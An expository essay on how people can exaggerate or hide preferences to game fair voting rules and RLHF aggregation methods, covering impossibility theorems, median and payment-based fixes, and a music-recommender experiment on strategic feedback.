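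Every deterministic egalitarian rule fails even this if people may approve nothing in a round. Suppose Ana and Ben choose between a French and an Indian restaurant for two weeks. Ana likes both in week one but only the French one in week two. If Ana admits this, the worst case is that Ben likes neither restaurant in week one and only the Indian one in week two. The rule then gives Ben week two, because Ana already has a win. Now suppose Ana claims to like neither restaurant in week one. If Ben's report leaves any way to give both of them a win, the rule has to choose French in week two. If it doesn't, the two reports mirror each other and a tie-break decides. When the tie-break favours Ana, the lie guarantees Ana two good dinners whatever Ben reports. (When it favours Ben, Ben has the same opportunity.)

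Submitting a blank ballot is one of the crudest forms of exaggeration, and an assistant can block it by rejecting blank ballots. Elkind and colleagues argue that a person with no opinion is better understood as approving every option. They prove that an egalitarian rule can satisfy non-obvious manipulability if everyone approves at least one option in every round.

The theorem assumes a tie-break that compares voter 1's satisfaction first, then voter 2's, and so on, although the paper's introduction calls it leximin. If two people disagree in all three rounds, voter 1 always gets their choice in two of them. The theorem doesn't establish whether a tie-break that treats voters equally, as leximin does, would also work. Non-obvious manipulability also doesn't protect against a liar who knows the group well. In the example with three cuisines, everyone approves exactly one option each week,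 and Ana's lie still succeeds.

### Giving each group its share

An egalitarian rule ignores how many people are on each side, so many researchers prefer some form of proportionality over time. One standard version is *proportional justified representation*, or PJR. A group agrees in a round if there is at least one option that all its members approve. If *g* of the *n* voters agree in ℓ rounds, PJR requires at least ℓ*g*/*n* rounds, rounded down, in which someone in the group approves the winner.

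Suppose three people out of ten agree in 15 of 20 rounds. Then 15 × 3/10 = 4.5, so PJR guarantees the group at least four rounds whose outcome pleases at least one member. This is a weak guarantee, because those wins could be spread among different members. Plain *justified representation* is weaker still and requires only one win whenever the formula gives 1 or more. Perpetual Phragmén, the load-sharing rule from the previous section, satisfies PJR, but voters can free-ride under it.

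It is natural to wonder whether a cleverer rule could avoid that. For committees, the answer is no. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, considers rules that fill *k* seats using approval votes. The theorem asks very little of them:

- If a candidate's supporters make up at least 1/*k* of the voters and approve nobody else, that candidate gets a seat. (This need hold only when the voters divide into separate parties with no overlap.)
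- Nobody can gain extra approved candidates, while keeping the ones they had, by leaving names off their ballot.
- A candidate whom nobody approves doesn't get a seat.

With at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters divisible by *k*, no rule meets all three conditions. The core of the proof has three voters, three seats and four candidates, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

1. Voter 1 approves *a* and *b*, voter 2 approves *c*, and voter 3 approves *d*. Proportionality gives seats to *c* and *d*. The last seat goes to *a* or *b*, and since the names are arbitrary, call the winner *a*.
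2. Now let voter 2 approve *a* as well as *c*. The committee must still be *a*, *c*, *d*. Otherwise voter 2 could leave *a* off the ballot, return to step 1 and get both.
3. Next, let voter 1 approve only *b*. Proportionality requires *b* and *d*. The third member can't be *a*, because voter 1 could then have gained in step 2 by hiding their approval of *a*. So the committee is *b*, *c*, *d*.
4. Eleven more changes of this kind lead to ballots on which voter 1 approves *a* and *b*, voter 2 approves *c*, and voter 3 approves *a* and *d*. The committee must now be *a*, *b*, *c*. But if voter 3 hides their approval of *a*, the ballots are those of step 1 again, and the committee contains both *a* and *d*.

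Every lie in the argument consists of hiding an approval, so free-riding alone is enough to cause the conflict.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to repeated decisions, because a committee can seat each candidate only once, while a group can go back to the same restaurant every week. The proof relies on there being only four possible committees. With repeats allowed, there are 20 combinations, and the contradiction disappears. Three voters with three rounds can each decide one round, which is strategyproof and gives everyone their share.

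### How much of the conjecture is already proved?

In March 2026, Borodin and Lueger wrote that it was reasonable to conjecture the same conflict for repeated decisions, but that nobody had proved it. Much of the conjecture follows from a theorem they do not cite, in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* by Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022). In that paper's model, voters approve parties, and each party can win several seats. Elkind and colleagues note that this is equivalent to repeated voting by people whose preferences never change, so a party that wins three seats is like a restaurant that wins three weeks.

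The fairness condition is again weak. If at least ℓ/*k* of the voters approve one particular party and no other, that party must get at least ℓ of the *k* seats. Delemazure and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can meet this condition and also be *anonymous*, meaning that swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. The proof covers elections with at least three seats, at least four parties, and a number of voters that is a multiple of 2*k*. The researchers turned the smallest case, with six voters and three seats, into a logical formula with more than 21 million constraints, and a solver took less than a minute to show that nothing satisfies it. They then verified the whole theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

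A rule that is strategyproof for repeated decisions must also be strategyproof when voters' preferences stay the same in every round, and PJR is at least as strong as the condition in the theorem. So no anonymous rule can be strategyproof and satisfy PJR for every number of voters and rounds.

That leaves rules that treat voters differently, for instance by giving them a fixed order. Delemazure and colleagues conjecture that the impossibility holds without anonymity too, but the question appears to be still open. Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2026) cite the 2022 result in the August survey of related work in *Approval-Based Apportionment* and mention nothing that goes further.

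The theorem also requires at least twice as many voters as rounds, so it applies to six people who make three decisions but not to five friends who have dinner together every week for a year. Delemazure and colleagues note that the two aims are compatible when a rule gives each option a probability instead of a whole number of seats. An assistant could draw a friend at random each week and let that person choose, though over a few weeks some friends may be drawn much more often than others.

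Delemazure and colleagues consider a weaker form of strategyproofness that applies only to voters who get nothing from the outcome, since they have the best excuse for lying. Sequential proportional approval voting fails even this weaker requirement. The only Thiele rule that satisfies it along with a minimal representation requirement is the one that maximises the number of people who get at least one win. Once everyone has a win, that rule ranks all options for the remaining rounds equally, so the tie-break decides them.

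### No gain in the current round

Borodin and Lueger weaken the requirement in a different way. Their *online strategyproofness* requires only that a voter can't get a better result in the current round by lying in it, with the earlier rounds and everyone else's current votes held fixed. Many rules that are fair over time satisfy this, including all weighted approval methods, Perpetual Phragmén, and the version of the Method of Equal Shares that stops once voters can't pay for any option from their virtual budgets.

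This is because, under all these rules, the winner stays the same if a voter withdraws support from a losing option. Adding support for an option can therefore only make that option win or leave the winner unchanged. So a voter who dislikes this round's winner can't gain by lying. Withdrawing support from a losing favourite changes nothing, and falsely supporting another option can only help an option they don't want.

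Online strategyproofness counts only a person's satisfaction in the round where they lie, so it leaves out any benefit in later rounds. It therefore allows the lie in the previous section, where one of four friends hid their approval of the French restaurant, gained nothing in week one and won week two.

Borodin and Lueger defend the weaker condition for people who care mainly about the present or can't foresee later votes. Neither description fits a group that adopted an assistant because its members expect to keep meeting. The condition is even less useful against complaints made after a round, since they come too late to affect that round. An assistant that believes every complaint, like the one Dana and Eli share, would therefore satisfy the condition as far as complaints are concerned.

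### How much can one liar cost a group?

If lying can't be ruled out, it matters how much damage it does. Borodin and Lueger call this the *price of manipulability* and measure it by how a group's guaranteed share changes when its members lie.

Plain justified representation still holds when one person lies. It guarantees a group only one win, and a person who lies successfully must have at least one win, which counts for the group. Proportional justified representation (PJR) is less robust, because when one of *g* members votes falsely, the others may be left with a guarantee based on *g* − 1 people, which is lower by about ℓ/*n* rounds.

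In the earlier 20-round example of four people out of ten who always agree, one liar reduced the group's guarantee by two rounds. Over 200 rounds, the guarantee would drop from 80 to 60. The loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds *T*, which is why Borodin and Lueger describe it as being of order *T*. It stays at a quarter of the group's guarantee however many rounds there are, and would be half for a group of two. If all four members lie, each may have only their individual guarantee of 20 rounds in 200, and these could be the same 20 rounds for everyone.

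However, the proof shows only how far the guarantee can fall. It doesn't construct an election in which a group loses that many rounds, and Borodin and Lueger say it is unclear whether any rule allows such a large loss. A rule often gives a group more than the guaranteed minimum, so the actual loss from one liar could be much smaller.

### Taking turns

Borodin and Lueger also describe a rule that is strategyproof and comes close to PJR. *Temporal Serial Dictator* puts the voters in a fixed order. In each round, the rule picks an option that the next voter in line approves. After everyone has had a turn, the order starts again.

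Only the chooser has any influence, and an honest chooser always gets something they like, so nobody gains by lying. The rule also keeps no record of satisfaction that anyone could distort. For the three French-lovers and two Indian-lovers, it still produces the fair result of three French dinners and two Indian ones every five weeks.

The rule satisfies PJR exactly at the end of each full cycle, when every group of *g* people has had *g* turns, but groups can fall behind in the middle of a cycle. Suppose the last five people in a group of ten always agree with each other and never with the first five. After five rounds, PJR requires them to have two wins and they have none, but after ten rounds they have the full five. The shortfall is never more than the size of the group, however many rounds there are. Such a shortfall matters little to people who meet every week for years, but it matters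 a lot to a committee with only two decisions to make, because the rule then fails even plain justified representation.

The main cost is that the chooser can overrule everybody else. Here is a small case with four voters, where the chooser's vote is in bold:

| Round | Votes (1, 2, 3, 4) | Serial Dictator | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **B**, A, A, A | B | A |
| 2 | A, **B**, A, A | B | A |
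| 3 | A, A, **B**, A | B | A |
| 4 | A, A, A, **B** | B | A |
| Rounds each voter likes | | 1 | 3 |

Every voter would be better off if the group followed the majority each time. PJR doesn't rule out the worse outcome, because each pair of voters agrees in only two of the four rounds and is entitled to one win. The four voters could avoid it by all agreeing to vote for A, even on their own turns. This joint lie would triple everyone's satisfaction, although each voter would be tempted to break the agreement when their turn came.

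Some of the waste is easier to avoid, because when the chooser likes several options, the assistant could pick the one the others like most. This remains strategyproof as long as people care only about whether they approve the winner. The chooser gets an approved option either way, and the others face an ordinary approval vote over a list they can't change. But a chooser with even a slight favourite would have a reason to list only that one. The method also doesn't help in the table above, where the chooser's list has only one option.

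### Limits on how often anyone loses

A rule could try to keep everyone's number of losses low instead of guaranteeing each group a share of wins. That is impossible if people keep disagreeing. When one person always wants French food and another always wants Indian, one of them must lose at least half the time. The bounds proved by Kozachinskiy and colleagues therefore depend on conflicts being rare.

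With two options per round, a pair of voters is in conflict if there is no option they both approve. The *conflict number* *C* is the largest number of rounds in which any one pair is in conflict. (With *k* options, the definition also covers larger sets of up to *k* voters.) Over *T* rounds, some strategy for choosing winners keeps everyone's losses to at most about

*T*<sup>1−1/k</sup> × *C*<sup>1/k</sup>,

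ignoring logarithmic factors. For two options this is √(*TC*). If no pair conflicts more than 4 times in 10,000 rounds, the formula gives 200 losses, or 2% of the rounds. If *C* is close to *T*, as it is for the five friends, the bound allows someone to lose nearly every time and is no use.

The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists, but the only known way to find one is an exponential-time search. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also give a practical rule with a weaker bound. Each loss multiplies a voter's weight by a number slightly above 1, and the rule picks the option whose opponents have the least total weight. With two options, losses grow roughly as *T*<sup>2/3</sup> instead of *T*<sup>1/2</sup>.

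Simpler rules do much worse, even when no pair conflicts more than once. Majority voting can make one person lose every round. If that person always insists on pizza, a different pair insists on curry each week, and everyone else accepts both, curry wins every time by one vote. A rule that satisfies the most dissatisfied person whenever there is no tie for that position can still leave someone losing about half the rounds. In the proof, a voter with one more loss than everybody else keeps overruling the rest of the group, who then all have a loss too. So giving absolute priority to the unhappiest person can fail badly even if everyone is honest.

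All these bounds are calculated from the reported approvals, whether or not those are true. They still protect honest voters, whose reported losses are their true ones. They also cover a person who hides approvals, because that person has fewer true losses than the record shows. But *C* also comes from the reports, so one person can add false conflicts to the record by repeatedly pretending to object to popular options. The practical rule gives them a reason to do this, because every recorded loss increases their weight. If false objections raise *C* from 4 to 400 in the example above, the limit on everyone's losses rises from 200 to 2,000.

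## Do methods that train AI on human feedback reward exaggeration?

The voting rules in the previous sections use lists of options that people approve, whereas RLHF uses comparisons of a model's outputs made by people called *labelers*. In this section, the labelers are also the stakeholders, because they care how the trained model behaves.

Whether a labeler gains by exaggerating depends mostly on how the developer combines the estimates for different people. Labelers gain from one kind of lie when the developer maximises the total, and from almost the opposite kind when the developer protects the least satisfied labeler.

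### From comparisons to a reward estimate

Most methods assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the formula for labelers' mistakes from the first section with β set to 1. The larger the gap *r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*) between the values of outputs *i* and *j* to a labeler, the more often the labeler prefers *i*. Training looks for the values that make the observed answers most likely. For a single pair of outputs, the best fit is *r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of answers that favour *i*. A labeler who picks *i* 73% of the time gets an estimated gap of 1, and one who picks it 95% of the time gets a gap of about 2.9. So a labeler who only compares outputs can still exaggerate, by answering more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

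Comparisons reveal only how much more a labeler values one output than another. Adding 10 to every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers alone can't show whether someone is happy or miserable overall. Theoretical work usually also assumes that rewards are *linear*. Each output has a list of features, such as how detailed or friendly it is, and each labeler has a weight for every feature. The reward is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. An output with none of the features is then worth zero to everyone, which gives all labelers a common starting point.

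### Protecting the least satisfied labeler

The simplest approach is to pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model, but the result can neglect a minority's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labelers with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

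Their alternative sorts the labelers into groups and fits a separate reward model for each. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest estimated reward from the current model and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward. The aim is to make the lowest group reward as high as possible, as in the egalitarian rule, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In one test, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons judged by the second group's tastes, while a model trained on the pooled ten-to-one data did so in 45%. The simulated labelers had no reason to lie, but real labelers would have one, because the method always helps whichever group seems worst off.

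*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025), proves this with a small example. Labeler 1 weights the two features (1, 0), and labeler 2 weights them (1/2, 1/2). Option *a* has features (1/2, 1/2), and option *b* has (3/4, 0). If labeler 1 reports (1/2, 0), every option appears half as valuable to them as it is.

| | Option *a* | Option *b* |
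|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2's true reward | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| **Lower of the two, honest reports** | **1/2** | **3/8** |
| Labeler 1's reward according to the lie | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| **Lower of the two, with the lie** | **1/4** | **3/8** |

When both labelers report honestly, *a* has the higher minimum and wins. The lie makes *b* win instead, which raises labeler 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers labeler 2's from 1/2 to 3/8. The report (1/2, 0) is only one of many lies that work. The paper's proof uses (1, −1), in which the labeler pretends to dislike the second feature.

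In a system that learns only from comparisons, labeler 1 would tell this lie by answering less consistently, because halving every weight shrinks every gap between outputs' scores. Suppose one output has a full unit more of the first feature than another and they are otherwise the same. An honest labeler 1 prefers it 73% of the time, but would have to choose it only 62% of the time to tell the lie. Seeming to care less about every feature makes labeler 1 look badly off only because the linear formula treats small weights as low satisfaction. In a system that asks for ratings, the same labeler could give everything a low score.

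MaxMin-RLHF also fits rewards to groups, so one liar among thirty people with similar tastes would barely change the group's estimate. The example applies most directly when each stakeholder is treated as a separate group, or when a whole group lies together.

### Maximising the total

If the developer adds up the estimates instead, the lie in the table no longer works. With honest reports, *b* now wins by 9/8 to 1. If labeler 1 reports (1/2, 0), the totals tie at 3/4 each, so labeler 1 loses that advantage by understating everything. Labeler 2 now has a reason to lie instead. Reporting (1/2, 1) raises the estimate of *a*'s value to labeler 2 from 1/2 to 3/4, and *a* wins by 5/4 to 9/8. Using the minimum rewards people for seeming badly off, while using the total rewards them for seeming to care a great deal about the difference between the options.

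A single labeler can do a lot of damage this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove it for a method that maximises the total of cautious reward estimates. Their construction works out as follows with eleven labelers, if no labeler's list of weights can have a length above 1:

- Ten labelers care only about detail, with a weight of 0.1 each. The eleventh cares only about friendliness, with a weight of 1.
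- Option *a* has 0.9999 units of detail and nothing else. Option *b* has 0.01 units of friendliness and 0.99995 units of emoji, which nobody cares about.
- With honest reports, *a* wins by 0.9999 to 0.01.
- If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, *b* wins by 0.99995 to 0.9999.

The liar gains 0.01, and the group's true total falls from 0.9999 to 0.01. Exaggerating a love of friendliness wouldn't have been enough, because *b* contains so little of it. The lie has to be about a feature that happens to come with the liar's preferred option. The example is extreme, since it needs ten people with weak preferences and a limit that lets one person claim as much as all ten combined. But it shows that one liar among many can sometimes do a lot of harm.

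### The price of making honesty safe

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest possible true total reward, where *k* is the number of labelers. Collecting more comparisons does not raise this limit.

The proof treats each possible output as a candidate in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, along with Gibbard's later theorem for rules that use chance. A strategyproof method therefore has to follow one labeler, choose between two fixed outputs, or choose at random among methods of those two kinds. Suppose ten friends each have a favourite dish that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value another dish at 0.99. Serving one friend's favourite, whether that friend is fixed or drawn at random, gives a total value of about 1, while the compromise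 dish gives 9.9. Choosing between two fixed dishes fails when there are so many dishes that the compromise is unlikely to be one of the two.

This is a worst case that most groups won't match. It also assumes that people can rank the outputs in any order. Methods that do better have to restrict which rankings people can have or what the model can do.

### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose three people choose how spicy a shared meal should be on a scale from 0 to 6, and their ideals are 2, 3 and 5. The average is 3.33. If the person who wants 5 says 6, the average rises to 3.67, closer to their ideal. Every report affects the average, so anyone whose ideal differs from it can pull it closer by exaggerating.

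The median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the person who wants 5 reports 6 or any higher number. They can move it only by reporting a number below 3, which makes the result worse for them. Likewise, the person who wants 2 can move it only by reporting a number above 3. The person who wants 3 already gets the result they want.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Battling Influencers Game*, calculate how much people exaggerate when a system averages their reports. Their model applies to any system that adds people's inputs using fixed weights, and they suggest that it could describe groups competing to shape an AI model's training data. For example, suppose two people have ideals of 2 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 6. If both are honest, the average is 3.5. But the first person reports 0 to pull the average down and the second reports 6 to pull it up, so the result is 3. Neither can bring the result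 closer to their ideal by changing only their own report, so this is an *equilibrium*.

If two people's ideals are 1 and 2, their equilibrium reports are 0 and 4. The second person gets exactly 2, but only by reporting an ideal on the opposite side of the midpoint. Wu and colleagues prove that if everyone's ideal is different, then in every equilibrium at most one person doesn't exaggerate as far as the scale allows, and that person gets exactly what they want. The result therefore depends on the limits of the scale as well as on what people want, so the exaggerations don't cancel out neatly.

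### A median for reward models

A median is harder to use when people care about several features at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the best fit described above. It works like this:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data make plausible.
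3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, and do this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the model behaviour whose reward is highest when judged by the least favourable of these medians.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors mean labelers may still gain by lying. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so collecting four times as many roughly halves it. The comparisons must also cover all the behaviour that a lie might bring about, not just the behaviour that is best for the group.

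All this requires a *hyperrectangle* condition, which means that the model can set its average level of each feature independently of the others. A developer might be able to make answers friendlier without making them any less detailed. When features trade off against each other, taking medians is no longer enough. Options *a* and *b* from the earlier example show why, since *b* has more of the first feature and less of the second. Suppose there are three labelers with these true weights:

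| Labeler | First feature | Second feature | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *b* |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | *a* |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | *a* |
| **Median** | **1** | **3/4** | ***a*** |

With honest reports, *a* wins by 7/8 to 3/4. If labeler 1 doubles their weight on the first feature to 2, the median for that feature also rises to 2, and *b* wins by 3/2 to 11/8. Labeler 1 has used the median for one feature to change a choice that also affects the other feature.

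The condition prevents this because the model can then give each feature as much or as little as possible, depending only on whether its median weight is positive or negative. An honest labeler who disagrees with the sign can't reverse it by exaggerating. Under the condition, and if the labelers' true weights come from a common distribution, the method also approaches the highest possible total as the number of labelers and comparisons grows. (The comparisons have to grow faster, since part of the error bound is proportional to the number of labelers.)

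The median resists exaggeration, but using only its sign amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If three labelers always want longer answers and two always want shorter ones, the model gives long answers every time, and the two in the minority never get what they want.

### Counting directions instead of strengths

An August 2026 paper by Wojtowicz and colleagues, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, drops strength of preference. It assumes linear rewards and treats each use of the model as a choice between two outputs. The system records only which output each person prefers, and it can combine these votes by any rule under which an extra vote for an output never makes that output less likely to be chosen. The paper proves that all such methods are strategyproof. This extends the earlier result for majority voting between two restaurants, because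 each choice has two options and doesn't affect the others.

One of these methods, the random draw from the previous section, sometimes gives a minority what it prefers, because the system picks one person by chance for each choice and follows their preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce this draw, at least approximately, through the randomness in its answers.

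Ordinary pooled RLHF produces answers that have the same average effect on people's rewards as drawing a random labeler for each choice and copying one of that labeler's answers. An honest labeler with a weak preference sometimes picks the output they like less, so they can gain by always picking the one they prefer. This exaggerates their preference, but it can't give them more than one full vote. Once everybody answers this way, the method is strategyproof. The result requires the model to face the same mix of choices in training and in use, and to sample its answers instead of always giving the most likely one.

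Drawing a random person ignores how strongly people feel, so it usually favours a large majority with a weak preference over a few people who care intensely about the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no limit in the worst case. It was modest in their four sets of real human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and self-driving car dilemmas. But in the chatbot data, some of the 2,387 people did worse than if the model had picked between outputs at random. The researchers can prevent this by setting a minimum reward for each person and giving extra weight to those who would fall below it. However, these weights depend on people's reports, and the random draw is guaranteed to keep people honest only when the weights don't.

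### When the model looks for the single best answer

The answer changes when training searches many possible outputs for the one with the highest estimated reward. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons from people with different preferences ranks outputs by *Borda count*, which is each output's average win rate against all the others. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any value.

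Borda count is the 3, 2, 1, 0 points system under which Alice, in the first section, got Indian food by pretending to dislike Thai. The same lie works here because each point is one comparison won. If Alice falsely claims that she prefers Indian to French, and Greek to Thai, Indian beats Thai by seven wins to six. She doesn't have to say how strongly she feels, because moving Indian to the top of her ranking and Thai to the bottom has the same effect. The two-option result above doesn't prevent this, because here Alice's answers about Thai and Greek food affect whether Thai or Indian wins.

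Borda count also gives people with a lot at stake a motive to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The model learns to provide less of this information, which helps most users a little and harms poorer students a lot. If those students knew how the training worked, they could express a real complaint through false answers, ranking the grant above everything else and the most popular alternatives last.

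### Charging for influence

Another way to discourage lying is to make people pay for the effect of their reports. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a single model. The developer maximises the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for changing the original model. Without payments, a group can gain by understating the value of its least favourite response, whatever the others report. This holds for any group that sees some value in every response but prefers some responses to others.

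The proposed solution adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory. Each group pays the difference between what the others could have had without it and what they actually get. An example from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows the effect. Labeler 1 has weights of (1, 0), labeler 2 has (0, 1), and the options are the same *a* and *b* as before. Leaving out the penalty term, the payments work out as follows:

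| Labeler 1's report | Winner | Labeler 1's true reward | Payment | Reward minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, (1, 0) | *a* | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| False, (1, −1) | *b* | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Without payments, labeler 1 gains a quarter of a point by lying. Payments turn that gain into a loss of a quarter, because labeler 1 has to pay for the 1/2 that labeler 2 no longer gets. Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is always the best strategy under these payments. In their experiments with real language models, labelers could benefit from lying when there were no payments.

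Charging participants suits hospitals that already share a bill better than friends choosing dinner. Rewards have to be comparable with money, and poorer participants may be unable to pay for something they badly need. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. These schemes are more promising for questions where people share some evidence, such as whether an answer is clear, than for finding out how much one person minded a particular dinner. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model labelers who choose both how much effort to make and whether to be truthful, so their work is also relevant to the careless reviewer from the first section.

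### When training repeats

Nearly all of these results cover a single round, in which people report once, the developer trains once, and nobody gets priority for having lost before. MaxMin-RLHF returns to the worst-off group many times but uses the same reports throughout. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies repeated feedback, but its system gives more weight to people whose earlier reports proved accurate, not to those who had lost.

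To see what priority for earlier losers would change, take the MaxMin example again and suppose that the system chooses between *a* and *b* every month. It adds each labeler's reported reward to a running total and picks the option that leaves the lower total as high as possible. Labeler 2 is honest, and labeler 1 reports some fixed percentage of their true reward. The arithmetic gives these results:

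| Labeler 1 reports | Choice if there is only one round | Share of rounds won by *b* in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | *a* | 0 |
| 90% | *a* | 1/7 |
| 70% | *b* | 1/2 |
| 50% | *b* | 1 |

A 10% understatement has no effect in a single round, because *a* still has the higher minimum. Over many rounds, the small differences add up until labeler 1 seems far enough behind to deserve *b*. The record therefore makes modest lies worthwhile, and those are also harder to notice. It does limit the damage from the 70% lie, since labeler 2 falls behind after each *b* and the system then compensates them with *a*. The 50% lie gets past this protection, because *b* now seems to give both labelers the same reward every time. (If a one-shot system can mix the options at random, it responds to these lies in the same proportions.)

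Methods that are strategyproof in one round can lose that property over repeated rounds too. If a developer holds a majority vote before each update and gives the losers more weight in the next one, labelers can free-ride by voting against an option that is sure to win. A weighted median has the same weakness if its weights depend on past reports.

Charging people for their effect on the current round doesn't solve this either. A free-rider's false vote changes nothing in the round where they cast it, so they would pay nothing for it. To deter the lie, the system would also have to charge for its effect on later rounds, which requires predicting what people will want in those rounds.

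Repetition also makes it easier to learn how to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that labelers become strategic once they understand how a system combines their feedback. Someone who complains every month can see whether the next result improves, and so has a better chance of working this out than from labeling data once. Wu and colleagues show that people can reach the extreme reports in their model by responding in turn to what others have reported, without knowing what anyone else really wants.

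## Do people really distort what they tell such systems?

No published study appears to have measured whether people exaggerate their dissatisfaction to an AI system that balances several stakeholders across rounds. The closest evidence is an experiment with a music recommender that each person used alone. It shows that people change their feedback when they expect it to affect what they get later, and some described giving plainly false feedback. It is still unknown whether they would do the same if it meant a worse result for a friend.

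### Steering a music recommender

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people respond to songs differently when they want to influence a recommender. They recruited 750 people online and analysed results from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player chose songs at random whatever the participant did, so differences between the groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

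At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long participants listened to each song. A third group got no such information. The table compares people who had heard each message with people who hadn't.

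| What participants had heard | Average change in likes and dislikes per session |
|---|---|
| They would get personal recommendations | +3.6 |
| The algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes | +2.9 |
| The algorithm would pay more attention to listening time | −3.0 |

People who had heard about likes and dislikes used them on an average of 11.7 songs, about 80% more than the average of 6.4 among those who had heard about listening time.

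Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, so instructions that mention likes could prompt them to press the like button. But this doesn't easily explain the last row of the table, where the instructions never mentioned likes or dislikes. It also doesn't explain why people who expected recommendations made about seven more clicks on controls such as pause and back, which none of the instructions mentioned.

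If people were adapting to the algorithm to get better recommendations, knowing how it worked should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong sign that the two kinds of information reinforced each other in this way. They suggest that people who wanted good recommendations relied on their existing belief that likes matter most on services like Spotify. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

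Much of the behaviour in the table may also have been honest. Someone who enjoys eight songs but doesn't usually press the like button gives the recommender better information by pressing it. The researchers didn't separately measure what each person thought of the songs, so they couldn't tell whether an extra like was honest.

The clearest reports of false feedback come from a post-experiment survey that asked people whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it. One person sometimes avoids liking a song they enjoy because they don't want a feed full of similar artists, which is close to free-riding. Another hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing similar bands. A third tries to be unpredictable by liking videos they dislike and disliking videos they like.

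About 47% of the answers described deliberate attempts to shape future recommendations, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These percentages are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, which seem to have disagreed a lot (the 47% figure has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points). The question gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have led people to recall more of it. The 47% also includes people who only make their real tastes more obvious, for example by quickly leaving a page that doesn't interest them, so the share who give false feedback is probably lower.

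The promise of recommendations led people who used music services more than once a week to add 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for less frequent users. If frequent users responded more because they had more to gain, members of a group that relies on an assistant every week may be more inclined to shape its record than people who use it once. Older and younger participants both adapted their behaviour, but younger ones did so more by skipping songs.

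The biggest difference between a music recommender and a shared assistant is whether a lie harms other users. A listener who misleads a music recommender usually wants it to serve them better, and other listeners lose nothing. If one of five friends misleads the restaurant assistant, another may have to give up a turn. Guilt or fear of discovery could make people more honest in a group, while rivalry could make them less honest. The experiment offers no evidence on which effect is stronger.

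It also seems to be the only experiment of its kind so far. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) cites one other study, by Haupt and colleagues, as empirical support for this sort of behaviour, but Cen and colleagues list that study among those that rely mainly on self-reports. Shirali's paper is theoretical and considers people who are tempted by content they don't value much, such as a music fan who wants calm songs for work but can't resist a favourite singer. To change what the algorithm offers, they have to turn down tempting content now, which is worth doing only if they care enough about future recommendations. A false complaint about a dinner that is already over requires no such sacrifice, so even a fairly short-sighted person could find it worthwhile.

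### Rigging model leaderboards

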